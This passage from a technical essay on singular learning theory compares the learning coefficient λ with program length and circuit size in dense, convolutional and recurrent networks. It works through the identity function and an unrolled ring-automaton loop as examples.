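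Like the identity, this function is a counterexample in the dense layer to the claim that short programs have low coefficients. It fits the claim much better in the convolutional layer, where λ is 3/2 rather than 500,000. Both results matter because both kinds of layer are widely used. The ranking claim compares solutions within one architecture, so the difference in λ between the two layers doesn't bear on it directly. But λ can't rank filters within the convolutional layer, because all of them have λ = 3/2, even those whose three weights have millions of random digits.

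A commenter on Skalse's essay hoped that most details of an architecture would not matter, much as microscopic details often don't matter in physics. Skalse replied that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise noticeably differently, and that these differences come from the map from weights to functions. The ring example is an extreme case in which the same function is hard to learn in one layer and easy in the other.

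*Simple versus Short* observes that λ can be read as a parameter count in regular and mildly singular models, but not in more degenerate ones. This reading is exactly right in the identity and convolution examples, which show that λ and program length can disagree even where λ is easiest to understand.

### Loops that a feedforward network has to unroll

A program can run the same few instructions a thousand times in a loop, but the obvious equivalent feedforward network needs a separate copy of the loop body for each repetition, as in Chatterjee and Sudijono's construction. A commenter on Skalse's essay says that feedforward networks can't easily express some simple functions, including ones with a for loop.

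For example, take a ring of 100 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. The program repeats this 1,024 times. If l and r are the two neighbours, a ReLU network can compute the new value as

l + r − 2 · ReLU(l + r − 1)

A dense block for one step needs 200 hidden units, 100 to carry the cells and 100 for the ReLU terms. It has 40,300 weights and biases. Half the number of weights is an upper bound on λ, which gives the following comparison for the whole program:

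| Network | Weights | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, a separate block for each step | 41.3 million | 20.6 million |
| Recurrent, the same dense block at each step | 40,300 | 20,150 |
| Recurrent, the same convolutional block at each step | 15 | 7.5 |

Doubling the number of steps lengthens the program by about one bit. It doubles the first bound and leaves the other two unchanged.

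However, the first bound is far too high for this function. After two steps, the middle cell has entered the calculation twice and cancels out, so each cell depends only on the cells two places away on either side. After four steps it depends on the cells four places away, and after 1,024 steps on the cells 1,024 places away, which is the same as 24 places on a ring of 100 cells. One dense block with different connections can therefore replace the entire loop. By Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem, a wide enough feedforward network then has a solution with λ of at most 20,150, even if it has many more layers than it needs.

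Other rules have no known shortcut of this kind, and unrolling them gives the best available upper bound on λ. That doesn't prove that λ is large. The theorem in *From SLT to AIT* also bounds the learner's prediction error only from above. If the weights for a long unrolled loop occupy a tiny region, this bound is weak, but the learner may still predict well.

Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something very close to that. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops, so, like a feedforward network, it needs a new copy of the loop body for every repetition unless there is a shortcut. Circuit size is therefore probably a better guide than program length to λ in feedforward networks. It is still imperfect, because a circuit for the identity on 1,000 inputs needs only 1,000 wires, while a dense layer also has to learn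 to set the weights of all its other connections to zero.

A proof that some short looping program has no solution with low λ would refute even the weaker claim about short programs, for an architecture in everyday use. Such a proof would be hard to find. If a small network could compute the function, then by Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem every sufficiently large network would have a solution with low λ. The proof would therefore have to rule out all small networks, including ones that work nothing like the loop. Computer scientists have had little success proving results of this kind for general circuits. They haven't even proved that some yes-or-no problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of more than polynomial size.
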